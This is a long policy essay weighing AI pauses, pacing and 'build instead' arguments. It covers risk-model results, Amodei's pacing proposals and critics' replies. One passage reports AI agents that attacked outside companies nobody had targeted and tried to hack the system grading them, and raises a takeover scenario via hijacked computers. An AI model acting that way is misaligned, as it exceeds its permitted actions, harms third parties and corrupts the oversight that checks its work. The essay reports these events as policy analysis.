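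The value of learning first also depends on how well knowledge carries over. If half of that knowledge is no longer useful by the time AI reaches the top of the range, the learn-first policy needs research to be 107% as productive as in the main example, compared with 69% if everything carries over. Results like Anthropic's matter here because a method that works only on familiar tests might lose nearly all its value.

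Gan also compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its compute from capability research to safety research, then resumes its original pace. If all the knowledge from safety research carries over, starting immediately is best and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. This is still the best choice if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve. Waiting helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and half of the early knowledge doesn't carry over. In that case, the best time to start is month 9, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate start.

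This partly supports Bostrom's late pause, but it also suggests that starting too early is the smaller mistake. In that case, stopping nine months too soon loses only three percentage points, while in the main example a pause that begins in the last few weeks makes matters worse. Since nobody is likely to know exactly how close the dangerous stage is, this is a good reason to err on the early side. But even an early pause in Gan's model is late by the standards of 2023. The model starts only when AI has fully automated software engineering, so it doesn't support a pause at the level of GPT-4.

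Belrose also objected that safety research and capability research are almost inseparable. Companies used the same training to make chatbots polite and to make them useful, so a pause that allowed safety work might also let AI become more capable. In one version of Gan's model, compute used for safety research advances capability a fifth as much as compute used for capability research. The best year-long pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 49 percentage points, compared with 55 without this effect.

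### Overhang

An overhang won't necessarily cause a sudden jump in AI progress. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, limits on training compute lead to faster progress later only if the limits end suddenly or companies evade them, and progress can also return to roughly where it would otherwise have been.

Belrose expected chip performance per dollar to double every two and a half years, making it 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. Lifting a pause gradually would reduce the jump but not remove it. Belrose thought almost all the danger from misalignment came from sudden jumps. When AI improves gradually, developers can use one well-tested generation to help check the next and correct mistakes along the way.

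Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start of the 18 months lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even though nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. The chance falls because companies catch up afterwards.

During the pause, people live with the current model for an extra year, which adds 0.028 to the total danger. When work resumes, the company has four times as much compute as before and does research twice as fast, so development takes about 11 months instead of 18 and finishes only about five months late. People therefore spend less time with each of the later, more dangerous models, which subtracts 0.201 from the total. The step hazard doesn't change, because the company still takes the same steps.

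A pause avoids about the same amount of risk whenever it begins, but waiting gets more dangerous as the current model becomes more capable. On balance, a pause lowers the risk if it begins before month 12.8 and raises it if it begins later. If nothing is learned during the pause, starting it at month 15 raises the chance of catastrophe by almost eight percentage points.

Many people would conclude the opposite from the same catch-up, because rushing could make every advance more dangerous. Gan acknowledges this problem but doesn't calculate its effect on this pause. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly danger, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, and Gan's other inputs stay the same, the danger from these advances would rise by about 0.29, which is more than the pause removes. A pause at the very start would then raise the chance of catastrophe by almost three percentage points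 instead of lowering it by five.

A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued that progress may partly catch up after a temporary slowdown. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but the critical period just before its arrival would be shorter. Suppose a one-year pause now shortens that period by six months. If safety research is twice as productive during that period as it is now, the six months lost would cancel out the year gained.

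How companies use the extra chips therefore matters a great deal. Under the learn-first policy they also have four times as much compute after a year, but they use it for safety research and keep to the original pace. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly recommends moving slowly through the range of capabilities where safety work achieves the most. Keeping to a slow pace requires rules that continue after the pause ends. A government that let companies race again as soon as a pause expired might lose much of what the pause had gained.

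### When a pause helps, does nothing or hurts

A pause helps if researchers learn things that will protect people from later models, most of the danger still lies ahead, and existing models are safe enough to live with in the meantime. If all three conditions hold, the research doesn't have to be very productive. A pause in which nobody learns anything can also help, but only if catching up quickly afterward adds little danger.

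A pause does nothing for safety if existing models are harmless, nobody learns anything, and companies then resume at their old pace. It makes people less safe if it leaves them living alongside a model that is already very dangerous, unless research done during the pause offsets that risk. It also makes them less safe if companies learn little and then rush to make up the lost time.

Pacing has a similar weakness. Gan examines a rule that reserves minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which extends the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because people spend longer with each model. A ceiling on monthly danger can raise the chance further. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main example, and the chance of catastrophe at full speed is still 75%, the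 ceiling delays AI by more than four years and raises that chance to 95%, because the small danger in each month adds up over the longer period.

More safety research doesn't always require more time. In Gan's main example, a company that moves compute from its customers to safety research, while still developing AI at full speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 29 points. A year-long pause that moves compute from capability research to safety lowers it by 55 points. If the safety research achieved nothing, the company that kept developing would have given its customers worse service without increasing the danger.

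## Should people build towards a good future instead of halting?

The case against halting concludes that, since AI and its harms will come anyway, people should work towards good futures instead. Some of that work would be worthwhile, because safety research can make AI less dangerous even if nobody slows down. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the claims before it, and several of the people who have described a good future in most detail also want AI development to slow.

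### From "it will come anyway" to "build"

If nobody can change the course that AI takes, a halt is pointless, but so is an engineer's attempt to build a safer model or a charity's attempt to bring AI tutors to poor schools. This is the Idle Argument again, and anyone who uses it against halting has to accept it against building too.

The argument that bad outcomes come either way supports building only in a weaker form, in which advanced AI will arrive whatever people do, but people can still affect how it behaves, who controls it and how well prepared the world is. Anthropic has justified its work this way. Lawfare quotes the company describing a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". But according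 to Scientific American, Anthropic has said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, "is not inevitable".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk of building AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

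If that's right, inevitability is no longer an argument against slowing down. Companies choose how fast to improve their models, just as they choose how to train them. Competition pushes companies to cut safety tests short as well as to move fast, so anyone who thinks it makes slowing down impossible has as much reason to doubt that companies can steer AI. Rules that applied to every competitor would help with both problems.

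Building AI in order to steer it can also make advanced AI arrive sooner. Amodei says Anthropic can influence its rivals most when it leads them, but he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

Building and waiting work better together than separately. As an invented example, suppose superintelligence built today would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, and each year of safety work at the present level of effort removes 10% of the remaining risk. After *T* years at *E* times that effort, the risk would be 30% × 0.9^(*ET*).

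| | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 8 years, after a five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Present effort | 21.9% | 12.9% |
| Double the effort | 15.9% | 5.6% |

Doubling the effort cuts the risk by about a quarter if people have three years, and by more than half if they have eight. At the rate used in the earlier example with the same dates, the longer wait would also add about one percentage point of risk from war, pandemics and other dangers.

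Someone who favors building could reply that extra effort can replace extra time. In this formula, a little under three times the present effort for three years would achieve as much as the five-year pause. That may be realistic for some work, especially if AI systems do most of it. But more staff can't make a year-long clinical trial finish in a month, and legislatures and courts are slow however many people they employ. People have to choose between building and halting only if the two compete for the same money, skills or political support. An engineer who improves a model's safety rarely competes for these with a diplomat who negotiates a treaty.

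### What building for a good future means

The best-known picture of a good future with AI is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. They would design experiments, direct laboratory work and perhaps compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 or 10. He also expects large gains in mental health, economic development, peace and people's sense of meaning. He later explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for, which he thought both AI enthusiasts and safety advocates had failed to do.

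The essay offers little help with misalignment, because it describes a civilisation that has already dealt with the risks. Its answer to competition is for a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI, control the supply of chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation. This plan requires the democracies to win the race, so it gives them a reason to hurry.

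But in the same essay, Amodei explains that he usually writes about risks because market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, while the risks depend much more on what people do. If he is right, "AI is coming anyway" is a reason to work on preventing harm rather than on products that companies would sell without encouragement.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more practical programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, without giving one group power over everybody else. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, software that programmers can prove secure, and tools that let the public correct misleading posts. He argues that people tend to be freer and safer where defence is easy, as in the mountains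 of Switzerland.

This programme works well despite competition. A city that filters its air is better protected from a pandemic even if no other city does the same, so nobody has to negotiate a treaty. Air filters also don't threaten rivals, so they give rivals no reason to race.

Defences are less reliable against misaligned AI. Suppose they stop any one method of attack 90% of the time. They then have a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of stopping an attacker with four independent methods, but only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of stopping a more capable attacker that finds twenty. Good defences could therefore contain today's AI systems, or criminals who use them, and still fail against a superintelligence.

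Defenders can also fall behind much weaker attackers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing attempted defensive acceleration, but it found flaws far faster than developers repaired them.

Buterin would consider slowing AI down as well as building defences. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested starting by making people legally liable for harm from AI. If that wasn't enough, he favoured creating the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time, so that people could prepare.

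An older idea, which Bostrom named "differential technological development", is to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Bostrom recommends both speeding up the protective technologies and slowing down the dangerous ones, but people who use the idea to argue for building often mention only the speeding up. Suppose a dangerous technology is four years away and the protection against it is six. Researchers would have to work 50% faster to finish the protection in time, but only 20% faster if governments delayed the dangerous technology by a year.

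For AI, this means learning to detect and correct misalignment before building models clever enough to hide it. That would address the problem much more directly than better medicine or cleaner air. But companies earn far more from capable models than from safety research, and any company that moves staff and chips to safety may fall behind. In Gan's main example, adding safety research while development continued at full speed helped much less than a year-long pause devoted to safety.

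### A pause with a future after it

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, starts from nearly the same premise as the argument against halting. According to Axios' *First look*, its six authors think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until about 2040. They conclude that people should use that time to prepare, rather than that delay is pointless.

Under one plan, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies in several countries would then develop AI slowly and in the open, publishing everything except the model weights so that outsiders could check their safety work. This would give researchers more time to solve misalignment and keep any one company or government from gaining sole control. The plan depends on the agreement, because a country that slowed down alone would lose its lead.

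Plan A also includes a lot of economic growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers". Semafor's columnist thinks that existing AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, though the full benefits would require more data centres and other infrastructure. If so, people would give up less by pausing, though a pause wouldn't bring the very long lives that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would provide. The columnist also compares the plan to a fairy tale because world leaders would have to set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo accepts that they probably won't listen but thinks it is still worth recommending what would be good.

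Slowing down could even help AI arrive sooner in a form people accept. Rao (2026) summarizes this idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The history of nuclear power gives this some support, because accidents such as Chernobyl strengthened the movements that held the industry back for decades.

Some supporters of a pause think the case for it needs a more attractive picture of the future. They argue that many engineers work on superintelligence out of despair, because they see ageing, failing institutions and growing autocracy, and regard AI as the only way out. To these engineers, a pause looks like a slow death. The supporters think fewer people would be willing to gamble everything on superintelligence if they could see another route to a much better world.

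One route is to enhance human intelligence through biotechnology until people can solve misalignment, as Yudkowsky and Soares also propose. Another is to give up on superintelligence for a while and use weaker AI to cure diseases and extend lives. Supporters of these routes admit that enhancement might change people's values or still leave them unable to solve the problem. They also admit that weaker AI, better chips and better methods would keep making superintelligence easier to build, perhaps even by accident.

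Nobody has measured how many AI engineers act out of despair, but the argument fits what some opponents of a pause have written. Barnett opposes one partly because he wants faster medical progress. Bostrom's models also suggest that achieving part of such a vision would save lives as well as raise morale. A drug that slowed ageing during a pause would save many of the people who would otherwise die because of it.

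Other campaigners think people can decide what future they want after they have stopped AI. They compare this to a house fire, where you put out the flames before you discuss whether to keep living there. They have ideas for afterwards, such as better ways of making collective decisions and a right to appeal to a human when a computer decides something important about you. But they think everyone should have a say in those questions, and that settling them could take years.

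This is a good answer if catastrophe is close. A stop that prevents extinction is worthwhile even if nobody knows what comes next. But unlike a fire, AI also does a lot of good, and some people will die sooner without better AI. A pause makes AI safer mainly through what people do during it. So campaigners can wait to decide what kind of society they want, but well before then they need a research plan and some idea of what would end the pause.

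### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei had previously described a good future, but on 12 September 2026 he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow down to reach it. He still expected AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next generation. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies that nobody had asked them to target, and also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet through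 a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying misalignment in the models of that period was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, models could deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers had plenty to study, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Applied to the models of 2026, Belrose's point about feedback from real models supports slowing down.

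Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democracies then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators straight away.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Two days later, Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

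On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But at the start of December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws or real enforcement. They also reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new models entirely.

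### The proposed law

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five main parts:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Outside testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
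3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the same access as employees would check whether safety measures worked as companies described.
4. **A speed limit.** After building a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. An agency could make the wait much longer.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would block models that passed certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

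Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capability research. Amodei now prefers capability levels because they reward companies for making models safer, not just for going slowly. He would also let states pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm.

Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

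Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely.

Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a strong reason not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to oppose a pause that includes China. In January, he had agreed that a pause would be a good idea if every competitor joined. The benefits of AI are a stronger argument against a long pause than a short one. So his case against a global pause of a few years depends mostly on his confidence that developers can make AI safe while they keep building it.

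### Would these rules buy enough time?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports most of the proposed law but thinks it would delay dangerous AI by far too little. The group's model gives these median estimates, all very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
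|---|---|---|
| Legal waiting period of 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it keeps to it throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The estimates for the legal waiting period are generous, because they assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since its other research continued. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

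Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Gan guesses that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of later danger. Compounded monthly, 3.5 to 5 extra months would remove roughly 26–35% of that danger, one year 65% and two years 88%. These figures don't include the danger of living with existing models for longer. The rule on capability levels could add more time, but how much would depend on where the agency set the levels and how strictly it enforced them.

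Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. A five-month delay might just fit within the four-to-eight-month lead the AI Futures Project considered in another study, but a delay of many years would need an agreement with China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that fails and China is determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

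They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei's capability levels let companies continue once they have shown that a model is safe enough, so regulators have to be able to judge safety. Lifland prefers to cap the compute companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure. He thinks arguments over which models to block are unavoidable because nobody can assess these risks well, but he would still rather let the government decide than trust companies' own judgement. Amodei's main objection to a cap is that it would slow careful and careless companies alike. But rewarding companies for passing safety tests does little good if dangerous models can pass them too.

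In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the optimism behind the proposals, saying Amodei assumes without argument that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's AI, but doubts that they would be enough for superintelligence.

Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic's "Race to the Top", its attempt to make companies compete on safety. Amodei gives hiring as an example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same. Amodei acknowledges that a company can lead on safety without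 leading on capability, though with less influence. This concession makes it harder for Anthropic to justify staying at the frontier.

### Who should write the rules?

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, has attacked the proposals on other grounds, asking in September why AI companies needed Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). This is a fair challenge, and the companies have since shown that they can take some action on their own. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

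One company can't slow the whole field. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats Anthropic's statement that a pause by one company would only change "who the front-runner is". Companies may also need government help to slow down together, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" for now.

After the November essay, Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't. As a made-up example, if compliance cost $50 million, it would add 0.5% to a $10 billion budget but 50% to a $100 million one.

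The objection is weaker against rules that apply only to frontier AI, because most small custom models would fall outside them. A startup building a frontier model would still face the cost, but its model could be just as dangerous as a large company's. Exempting small developers is also risky, because people can download some powerful models and remove their safeguards. A law that helps Anthropic can also prevent a disaster, so Anthropic's motives don't determine whether the law is good.

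Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, also distrusts Anthropic's motives but wants more government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied to the September essay that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He thinks technology develops in the direction that makes money, so regulation can change its course. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei's worries didn't stop him from preparing to take Anthropic public. Its shares began trading in November.

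Karpf's most detailed objection concerns the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that governments require banks to admit supervisors and can fine the banks heavily. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If their salaries match those of AI engineers, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, many will hope for a job at the company. He thinks the result would look more like Enron, whose auditor failed to stop a massive accounting fraud, than like modern bank supervision.

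The November proposals would partly address this, because they would give evaluators a legal right of access and let the government block a model. Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), so it isn't quite fair to say he wants the industry to regulate itself. But the question of evaluators' pay remains, and Anthropic can change its mind about its own evaluators until Congress passes a law.

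OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, is more open to Karpf's criticism. It gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are good enough before passing each new limit. But as Constantin points out, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

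### Arrival, steering and time

The table compares what these people and groups believe about whether advanced AI will arrive, whether people can steer it, and how much extra time would help.

| Position | Will advanced AI arrive? | Can people steer it? | What is extra time worth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Yes, though people may delay it | Very little, because competition decides | Little for safety, in Barnett's view, and it costs lives |
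| Buterin | Probably | Yes, by developing defences first | A year or two could be vital in an emergency |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes, through careful development and new laws | A year or two could greatly reduce the risk |
| Altman and Brockman | Perhaps not superintelligence, which they would give up to keep human control | Yes, through shared limits | Enough to prove that safeguards work before each step |
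| Lifland and the AI Futures Project | Yes, but an agreement could delay superintelligence to about 2040 | Yes, if development is slow and open to inspection | Many years are necessary |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Eventually, but perhaps not for decades | Not with today's methods | Decades, so that more capable people can try |
| Karpf | Nothing about it is inevitable | Yes, through regulation and legal liability | It depends on who sets the rules |
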